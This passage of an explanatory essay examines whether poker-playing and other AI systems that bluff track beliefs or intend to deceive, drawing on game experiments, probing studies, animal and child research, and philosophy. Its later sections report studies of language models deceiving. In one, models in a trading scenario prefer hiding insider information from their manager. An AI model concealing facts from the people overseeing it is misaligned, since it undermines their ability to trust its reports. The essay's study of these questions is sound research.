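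The figures for GPT-5.4 come from 24 recorded matches of ten rounds. The researchers left out the opening rounds, which left 216 decisions. GPT-5.4's reports of its opponent's belief were typically off by about 0.16, while always answering one half would have been off by about 0.11. One half is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were usually close to it. GPT-5.4's reports might still have risen and fallen with the true beliefs, but swung too far and so had a larger error.

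Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief first did not reliably improve its forecast of the opponent's action. Its error was 0.059 with the belief report and 0.064 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A predictor that the researchers trained on other matches of the same kind had an error of 0.019. That training gave it an advantage, but its lower error shows that the match histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted.

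### Using a belief and working one out

In another test, Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed at each of 54 decisions from six recorded matches. The model chose the best action 52 times (96.3%) when it worked from the correct belief, compared with 36 times (66.7%) when it worked from its own estimate. It also did better with the correct beliefs than with beliefs taken from other matches, so the improvement came from the content of the beliefs and not just from having a number.

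This test shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief, but using it doesn't take much reasoning. A player in either role should do the opposite of what the opponent expects. If a seeker expects Ruth to choose 1, he will go to 1, so she should hide at 0. If a hider expects her to look at 1, he will hide at 0, so she should look at 0. Xie and colleagues point out that a simple rule like this could explain the result.

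Given the opponent's exact rules and starting state, GPT-5.4 calculated the opponent's action probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Both failures came from a single run that stopped early. Its difficulty was working out the opponent's beliefs from play alone, as a poker player must.

Qwen2.5-7B had a similar difficulty. After training to forecast action probabilities, it had an error of 0.012 when given the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 without them. Further training that left these details out of half the examples cut the error on unidentified opponents by about 32%, compared with the same amount of training that always included them. Forecasts improved for the level-1 and level-2 opponents but got worse for the level-0 opponent.

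Structured explanations did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In one experiment, a Qwen model learned to make its stated forecast, stated best reply and final move agree more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting one half. Making a model write out its reasoning had mixed effects on live play. It raised GPT-5.4's payoff as a hider against the level-2 opponent by 9 points per match, but lowered a larger Qwen model's payoff against win-stay/lose-shift by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider.

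Another set of matches resembles Shannon's demonstration. Against win-stay/lose-shift, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points out of 50 as seeker and 33.4 as hider. Against the level-2 opponent, it averaged only 1.0 and 0.5, and it lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. The model was good at exploiting a habit that depends on the last round, but not at beating opponents that were modelling it in return. Xie and colleagues had no comparable scores from before the reinforcement learning, so they couldn't say how much of this ability came from that training.

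The researchers were cautious about the study as a whole because it used one game with two choices, in which a simple reaction and a belief about the opponent often lead to the same move. Some tests had only six matches, most of the training results came from a single run, and the live and recorded tests used different instructions and settings. The opponents' beliefs were exact, but they were states of algorithms, not human thoughts. The researchers concluded that better play is evidence of adaptation but not, by itself, of theory of mind. Stronger evidence would require accurate predictions in live play, in tasks where tracking beliefs leads to different actions than following simpler cues.

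Hide-and-seek is also not quite a bluffing game, because neither player has a strong or weak position to misrepresent. A model might track beliefs better in poker, because its training text contains far more advice about what bets suggest than about hide-and-seek. But the study weakens the inference from winning to belief tracking, since it found winning without belief tracking in a game where beliefs matter and researchers can check them.

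### Hidden cards inside a network

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a neural network. They usually train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact, such as the opponent's card, from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on new hands, the numbers contain information about the card, but the network may not use that information to choose its moves.

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) probes a network that plays Indian rummy, in which each player arranges 13 cards into runs and sets. The network never sees the opponent's hand, but it does see which cards the opponent has discarded or taken from the face-up pile. Mohan first trained it to imitate a stronger program, then trained it against weak opponents. It went on to win 53.9% of its games against the stronger program.

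Mohan concluded from the probe that the network implicitly models the opponent's hidden hand, using the draws and discards that both players can see. A card that the opponent took from the face-up pile and hasn't discarded must still be in the hand. The other cards are harder to infer, but play offers clues. For example, a player who takes the seven of hearts may want the eight. In both cases, the network is estimating the opponent's cards, not the opponent's beliefs.

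*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player hold'em. A probe could tell what kind of hand a player held, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 98% of the time. Another probe estimated the player's chance of winning, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the true values. Both results concern the player's own position rather than an opponent's beliefs, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. A bluffer needs some idea of how weak her hand is, but that is only a first-order belief.

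The choice of probe also affects the result. Kamel and colleagues reached 98% with a small neural network as the probe, but only about 80% with a simpler linear probe. A more powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself when recognising the hand, instead of reading off a result that the model has already computed.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, guarded against this problem. They used linear probes on three language models that played several games, including a version of Kuhn's poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In four of five tests, including one on an opponent's hidden card, the probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. The researchers also trained equally simple predictors directly on the information in the instructions. In the matrix games, those predictors came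 close to the probes only when the task was to estimate an opponent's fixed habits, which mostly requires counting. The models had therefore done some of the inference themselves.

The models made poor use of the information they encoded. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the best response to the decoded information would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. They also tried steering, which means changing a network's internal numbers to shift one of its estimates, but this had only a weak effect on the network's actions.

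Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded information "beliefs", as game theorists do, but say it need not amount to beliefs in the sense used in philosophy of mind. The term refers to the models' estimates of hidden features of the game, such as a card or an opponent's strategy. Estimating that Sam has a jack is different from estimating that Sam thinks Ruth has a king.

There is some evidence that language models represent other people's beliefs, although it comes from stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that used false-belief stories to test two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In these stories, the reader knows something that a character doesn't, such as that someone moved an object while the character was out of the room. Probes could recover both what was true and what the character believed, so the models represented the two separately.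 The result also held for tasks that the researchers had not used to train the probes. According to the overview, this suggests that the representations affect behaviour.

The representation of the true state was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the wording. This would be a serious weakness in a bluffer, because Ruth's idea of what Sam believes about her hand is of little use if it changes when someone rephrases the rules.

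The network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) came closer to passing something like the test with the window. It observed simple software agents that moved around and collected objects. Sometimes two objects swapped places, either in or out of an agent's sight. The network learned that agents with a narrow field of view were more likely to have false beliefs about where objects were, and that they would act on those beliefs. With extra training, it could also report what the beliefs were. But it only observed the agents and was not rewarded for causing false beliefs.

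To show that a program's bluffs depend on tracking its opponent's beliefs, researchers would need to combine these methods. They would have to find an internal estimate of what the opponent believes about the program's hand, change that estimate, and check that this changes how often the program bluffs. An estimate of the opponent's cards would not be enough.

### Shrimps, children and poker players

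Animals also bluff, and some probably do so without thinking about their opponents' beliefs. A University of Rochester news release describes the biologist Eldridge Adams's work on *Gonodactylus bredini*, a two-inch mantis shrimp that lives in cavities in shallow tropical water. Mantis shrimps compete for these cavities, and a defender often threatens an intruder by spreading the appendages it strikes with. The blow is hard enough to crack a crab's shell.

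After it moults, a mantis shrimp is soft and can't hit hard, so an opponent could easily kill it in a fight. Yet this is when it relies on threats most, and the threats often work. Adams watched hundreds of confrontations, and he and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons built a mathematical model to explain why other shrimps don't learn to ignore threats. The model showed that some animals can bluff successfully while the system of threats remains stable, although biologists had expected widespread bluffing to make threats worthless.

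Adams compared the contests to draw poker, but von Neumann's game is a closer parallel. The best player in that game bets with high and low hands and checks with those in between. Similarly, both the strongest and the weakest shrimps threaten. A rival that challenged every threat would sometimes meet an animal that could seriously hurt it, just as Sam sometimes calls and finds that Ruth has the kings.

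Natural selection could have produced this behaviour much as regret matching produces a bluffing rate, by favouring what worked. The shrimp would then need only a tendency to threaten when it is soft, without any idea of what its rival believes. The observations don't rule out something more complicated. One test would be whether a soft shrimp still threatens a rival that has just watched it moult.

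Learning about minds can lead honest children to deceive. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science, they began with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie and randomly assigned them to learn about either mental states or, in the control group, physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The control group was significantly less inclined to lie.

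Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a finding that children who lie tend to understand minds, but it doesn't show which part of that understanding matters. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children's lying developed further if they had understood that people want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it. Self-control also predicted lying, but understanding that someone can have a false belief did not.

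The two studies are compatible, since the training covered mental-state concepts in general. Together they suggest that a child may start to lie only needing to understand that the other person can't see where the sweet is. Similarly, Ruth can bluff knowing only that Sam can't see her hand and doesn't want to lose 80 chips, without a detailed theory of what he thinks she has. However, Zhao and colleagues did not assign children to different kinds of training, so something else might explain the pattern they found.

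Adult poker players can think about their opponents' beliefs, but they may not do so every time they bluff. In *A Distinct Role of the Temporal-parietal Junction in Predicting Socially Guided Decisions*, Carter, Bowling and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains during a simple poker game against a human and a computer, then tried to predict each decision from the pattern of brain activity before it. Activity in the temporal-parietal junction provided information about the coming decision that activity in other areas did not. Many studies have linked this area, towards the back of the brain, to thinking about other people's beliefs.

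This information helped to predict bluffs against the human opponent but not against the computer. Carter and colleagues described it as specific to opponents who were both social and relevant to the player's future behaviour. People therefore seem able to make the same bet in different ways, depending on whom they are playing. If so, even a human's bluff is not a reliable sign that the bluffer is tracking the opponent's beliefs, although humans can do so. However, the scans can't show that the players were thinking about their opponent's beliefs, because brain activity can predict a decision without being about those beliefs.

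Whether the opponent adapts may also matter more than whether it is human. In *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* (Ogawa and Kameda, 2019), people played an economic game against three opponents: a person, a program that followed a fixed mixed strategy from game theory, and a program that learned from the player's choices. People played similarly against the person and the learning program, and very differently against the fixed one. The fixed program's future choices did not depend on what the players did, so they had no reason to wonder what it expected of them.

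## Whether a machine that bluffs intends to deceive

Someone can accept all the match results and still say that a machine only appears to bluff. On this view, Sam folds and loses the pot, but the machine did not intend him to believe anything. Whether this is right depends on what an intention to deceive is, which philosophers and computer scientists have defined in very different ways.

### Aims, means and side effects

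The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Without the word "intentionally", the definition would cover a white object that causes a false belief by looking red in a certain light.

There is a good argument that a poker program is more like the white object than like Ruth. The program maximises its winnings, and Sam's beliefs are not part of that goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car but not intending it to. Perhaps Sam's false belief, like the loss of Alice's car, is a side effect, in this case of the program collecting chips.

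The comparison fails because Bob would get his money whether or not the car burned, whereas a bluff usually earns nothing unless Sam misjudges the hand. Sam's mistake is part of how the bet makes money. Ruth, too, only wants the chips, and she would be just as happy if Sam folded because his phone rang. So the goal of winning chips doesn't rule out an intention to mislead, in Ruth or in a machine.

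Ruth bets because she expects Sam to think she has kings. Cepheus, the program that essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, also misleads opponents, but its training kept that strategy because it earned chips. Nothing in the program represents an opponent's belief as the link between its bet and the opponent's fold, so under the traditional definition, Cepheus probably doesn't intend to deceive.

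Thomas Carson loosens another part of the definition by requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. By this standard, a program wouldn't need to believe that its hand was weak, but it would still need to intend to make Sam believe that the hand was strong.

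Other philosophers also require that the deceiver work by producing evidence. By their definition, operating on someone's brain to make him believe in vampires isn't deception. Players also bet their strong hands, so a bet is evidence of strength and meets this requirement.

The robot guard's reasoner and Clark's lying machine are therefore the best candidates for intentional deception, ahead of the poker champions, because they choose what to say based on how it will affect someone's beliefs. Both are logic-based programs, which cannot bluff according to the old argument.

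### Predicting the bluffer

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach to attributing beliefs and intentions. On this approach, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. A rival view also requires an internal structure that corresponds to the belief, such as a sentence in an inner language.

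People already talk about simple machines in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat with dry ice next to its sensor. We naturally say that the thermostat takes the room to be colder than it is and turns on the furnace by mistake. But a description of the sensor and the switch predicts the behaviour just as well here.

Dennett also distinguished orders of intentionality, which he applied to the alarm calls of monkeys. Applied to a program that bluffs against Sam, they look like this:

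| Order | Description |
|---|---|
| zero | It follows a rule for how often to bet this hand. |
| first | It wants the pot and believes that its hand is weak. |
| second | It wants Sam to believe that its hand is strong. |
| third | It wants Sam to believe that it expects him to call. |

The cautious policy is to use a higher-order description only if it predicts something that the lower-order ones miss. For Cepheus, the zero-order description is the most accurate, because the program's table gives the exact probability of every move. The second-order description wrongly implies that Cepheus would stop bluffing once Sam had glimpsed its cards.

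A defender of Dennett could reply that nobody playing poker can consult the trillions of entries in Cepheus's table. Dennett pointed out that people predict a chess computer's moves by working out what a player who wanted to win would do, not by tracing its circuits. This is a good reason to treat Cepheus as wanting chips, but not as wanting Sam to hold a belief, because adding that second desire yields no more correct predictions, even for someone who has never seen the table.

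DeepNash, the Stratego program, has no table that anyone could read. An observer who assumes that it wants to pass off its Scout as a 10 can correctly predict that the Scout will keep chasing the opponent's 8. The observer could make the same prediction by assuming only that DeepNash moves the Scout as it would move a 10, which doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs.

Language models provide better evidence for a second-order description. Shkolnikov tested two of them, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of Alpha, a trading system that has used a secret tip and must then say whether it had inside information. In one version, its manager Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other, she has already learned about the tip. As in the test with the window, only the other person's knowledge changes.

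Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured concealment before the program picked an answer. The preference was stronger when Amy didn't already know than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, although the payoff was neutral. A system that wanted to keep Amy from finding out would behave like this. However, the effect depended heavily on the wording, falling from 59 points to 8 for Gemma and from 25 to 1 for Qwen when the question was phrased negatively instead of positively. A steady wish to mislead Amy would not explain that difference, so the second-order description predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size.

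### Definitions made for machines

Some researchers have tried to avoid the question of mental states by defining deception for artificial agents. The survey *AI Deception* defines it by behaviour and leaves out intention. In 2023, Ward and three co-authors kept intention but defined it by how an agent would behave if circumstances changed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied these definitions to a small war game that contains a bluff.

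Suppose Ruth commands a fort whose garrison is strong nine times in ten. She knows whether it is strong, but Sam doesn't. Sam sees whether she defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. He wants to attack only a weak garrison. Ruth gets 2 points if he doesn't attack. She also gets 1 point if she defends with a strong garrison or retreats with a weak one.

In equilibrium, Ruth always defends and Sam attacks only if she retreats. When her garrison is weak, defending is a bluff. Ruth deceives Sam about the garrison's strength if three conditions hold.

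Ruth intentionally causes Sam's decision not to attack. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose differently once that outcome was guaranteed. Ruth earns an average of 2.9 points by always defending. An honest policy of retreating when weak would earn her 2.8, because Sam attacks whenever she retreats. If Sam were certain not to attack, honesty would earn her 3 points and she would prefer it. So she bluffs to prevent the attack.

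**Sam has a false belief.** An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. Sam holds back, as he would if he had seen a strong garrison, and he would have attacked if he had seen a weak one. So he falsely believes that the garrison is strong.

**Ruth does not share the belief.** She would defend no matter what she observed. Because her behaviour doesn't depend on the garrison being strong, she doesn't count as believing that it is. (The paper's worked example has "weak" where the condition needs "strong".) Oddly, by the same test she doesn't count as believing that the garrison is weak either, although she has seen that it is.

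All three conditions hold, so the bluff is deception. Sahbane and colleagues also trained a simple learning program to play Ruth's side. It learned to bluff when trained without restrictions, but learned to be honest when they removed its ability to influence Sam's decision during training. The bluff therefore depended on its effect on Sam. However, this was a toy game with one round and an opponent whose strategy never changed.

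The definition of belief fits poker less well. In the hand with the missed flush, Sam should fold four times in nine if Ruth bluffs at the equilibrium rate. Suppose he rolls a die to decide. If he rolls a fold, he acts as he would if he had seen that Ruth's hand was better, so he counts as believing that it is. If he rolls a call, he counts as believing that she is bluffing. Yet his actual estimate is the same both times, a nine in thirteen chance that her hand is better. The definition replaces this probability with a firm belief that depends on the die.

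This definition also differs from the traditional one. It requires Ruth to intend Sam's decision, but it doesn't require her to intend his false belief.

### Intending the belief as well as the fold

Ward and colleagues partly close that gap in their 2024 paper. They say an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Intended outcomes include the steps towards a goal. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive anyway.

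The war game can also include Sam's belief as a separate step between Ruth's choice and his decision. If he were certain to believe that the garrison was strong whatever Ruth did, she could retreat when it was weak and he still wouldn't attack. She would prefer that, so she intends his belief as well as his decision.

This works only if the belief is part of Ruth's own model of the situation. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he didn't do so intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a program whose model of poker contains only cards, moves and payoffs can intend Sam to fold, but it can't intend the false belief that makes him do so.

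Since it is hard to inspect a program's model, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. A system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone guarantees that outcome. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. One program had learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

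Cepheus is like the first program. If the rules changed so that Sam had to fold whenever Cepheus checked, it would still follow its table and bet some worthless hands. By the behavioural test, the finished table doesn't intend him to fold. But the training procedure that produced the table would learn to check those hands if it were run under the new rules.

So the intention, if there is one, may belong to the training procedure or to the people who designed it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes the second approach and assesses intent at the level of design, by whether an algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause an outcome. That fits Ruth's friend with the instruction card, because Ruth designed the bluff. It fits Cepheus less well, because its designers wanted a program that won and left the training procedure to find the bluffs.

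Language models can adapt without retraining. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" once. It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, GPT-4 kept hinting. By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

The same test gave a strange result in another conversation. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Its behaviour changed once the user was certain to know how to make explosives, so a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach them. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. A similar experiment on bluffing would have the same weakness, because telling a model that Sam will fold anyway may change more than its expectation of a fold.

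The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat turns off the furnace if a heater next to the sensor guarantees the temperature, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent.

### Whose objective it is

Shkolnikov sets a higher standard for what he calls agency, which requires that the objective behind a deception belong to the system itself. He treats bluffing in poker as a long-established case of choosing deception because it is advantageous, but he doesn't think this shows that the program has an objective of its own.

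In another version of the trading experiment, he told the models to protect the position's gains and warned them that naming a secret source would forfeit the money. In a further condition, he also gave them the tactic of crediting public analysis and not mentioning the source. This raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Explicit directions for deceiving were therefore much more effective than a motive to deceive.

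Cepheus did better in this respect because it worked out how to bluff from the rules and payoffs alone. But its makers set its objective. It isn't obvious how much this should count against Cepheus, since Ruth didn't choose to be the kind of creature that wants money either. Shkolnikov answers that even a bacterium has internal states and biological objectives that its surroundings don't fully specify, whereas outside signals can fully explain what the models did in his experiments.

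One of his other tests would need changing for poker. He counts a language model as preferring a false answer only if it scores that answer higher than the true one, so a lower-scoring falsehood selected by chance doesn't qualify. But in Kuhn's three-card game, Ruth should bluff with a 1 only a third of the time, so checking is always more likely. The test would therefore treat all her bluffs as accidents. Chance does select the hands on which she bluffs, but she bluffs a third of the time because that rate pays. In a game like this, researchers have to explain the whole set of probabilities and not just the most likely move.

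### Symbols and their meaning

The philosopher John Searle thought that no test of behaviour could settle the matter. In his Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, he imagines himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce replies that a Chinese speaker would find convincing, even though he doesn't understand Chinese. Since a computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

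The same argument applies to poker. Suppose Searle has Cepheus's strategy written as numbers that mean nothing to him. Someone passes him a number, and he looks it up, rolls some dice and passes another number back. He may have just bluffed Sam out of a pot, but he doesn't know that he is playing cards or that Sam exists. He knows even less than Ruth's friend, who at least knows that the instruction is to bet.

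The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand even if he doesn't. He answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think this begs the question, because a system he carries in his head might have abilities that he lacks. Another reply is that symbols could acquire meaning through a machine's connections with the world, such as cameras and arms. Searle responded that the camera's signals would just be more symbols.

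Searle's argument matters less for bluffing than for conversation. A convincing reply in Chinese seems to express a thought, so people naturally ask whether anyone had that thought. The rules of poker require Sam to match a bet or give up the pot, and he can take the bet as a sign of strength whatever the player understands. So even if Searle is right, a machine can still deceive in the behavioural sense.

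To deceive Sam intentionally with a bluff, a player must intend Sam to believe that a hand is strong. That intention requires a thought about Sam, and on Searle's view a program can't have one merely by running. His objection applies even to the best candidates, such as the robot guard's reasoner. Its formula for "the thief believes that the robot has no key" would be a string of marks, given meaning by the programmers who read it. Searle would say the same about a number inside a neural network, even if it tracked Sam's beliefs perfectly.

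He also rejected Dennett's use of prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that water flowing downhill "tries to get to the bottom of the hill", which shows how easily we can attribute goals to something that has none. The example works against anyone who accepts any useful description, but less well against someone who prefers the simplest one that works. We can predict the water's path from gravity, without supposing that the water wants anything. If a program changed its bluffs whenever Sam's beliefs changed, there might be no simpler way to predict its behavior as well as by attributing goals to it.

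### What people call a lie

Experiments have also examined how ordinary people use these words. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States through an online work platform and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks for her, Ken says she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half of the versions, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happened to be true.

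The figures for lying are Kneer's own. Those for intention follow from the coefficients of his statistical model.

| Ken's statement | Ken | "He lied" | "He intended to deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | human | 92% | about 83% |
| false | robot | 92% | about 85% |
| true by accident | human | 75% | about 97% |
| true by accident | robot | 64% | about 78% |

People judged the robot and the human almost identically when the statement was false, but when it was true by accident, they were significantly more likely to think the human intended to deceive than the robot did. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

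Perhaps people are only speaking loosely, as they do when they say that a printer is refusing to print. Kneer mentions earlier research that tested this for claims that a machine knows something. Most participants still said that the machine literally knew, even when they could choose a metaphorical version with "knowledge" in quotation marks.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, got more mixed results from 498 people, each of whom read one of three stories. They rated the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100:

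| Story | Average rating | Said the robot's behaviour was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon. | 62 | 55% |
| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house. | 78 | 73% |
| A shop robot without feelings complains that it will be sore tomorrow. | 60 | 55% |

When asked to justify the robot's behaviour, 46 of the 166 people who read about the shop robot mentioned its programming or said that a robot can't deceive, compared with 14 of 169 for the care robot. In the filming story, 111 of 161 people said that the owner or manager of the house had also been deceptive. They seem to have looked for a person behind the machine, as one might look for whoever wrote the card that Ruth's friend is reading.

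The two studies are hard to compare because Rosero and colleagues asked about deceptiveness rather than intent and allowed people to answer "not sure". Neither study included a bluff in a game, where people may be more forgiving or less inclined to call it deception.

Such surveys measure the ordinary concept of lying. Kneer's story stated what Ken thought, so participants didn't have to decide whether a robot can think. Their answers suggest that the ordinary concept can apply to a robot, provided that the robot has the relevant beliefs. Surveys can't establish whether any real robot has them.

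### Deceiving, understanding and being conscious

People often conflate the claims that a machine deceives, that it understands and that it is conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia distinguishes intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things, from sentience, the capacity to feel. It notes that people who dismiss a computer's intelligence because it has no feelings seem to assume that thought requires feeling. Lubet made a similar assumption when he argued that a computer without fear could produce only a facsimile of poker.

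A program that regularly wins pots with worthless hands, because its opponents think the hands may be strong, deceives them in the behavioural sense. To show that the deception is intentional, researchers would also need evidence about how the program chooses its bets, and how much they need would depend on the definition. The training procedure behind Cepheus probably meets the 2023 definition, because it would change its strategy if opponents were guaranteed to fold, but it doesn't meet the traditional one, because it doesn't represent the opponents' false belief.

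Successful bluffing is only weak evidence of understanding, since a machine can bluff well using just a table of probabilities. Passing the test with the window when the cue was new to the machine would be stronger evidence. Dennett's approach would then support saying that the machine understood what the opponent believed. Searle would still disagree, and more evidence from the machine's play would not change his mind.

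Bluffing is not evidence of consciousness. Kuhn's proof doesn't require either player to feel anything, and the same bets are correct whether they come from a nervous person, a calm one or a printed table. Shkolnikov similarly thinks that agency implies neither intelligence nor consciousness. His examples are bacteria and the Venus flytrap, which act on biological objectives of their own. A machine might therefore deceive, even for an objective of its own, without being conscious.
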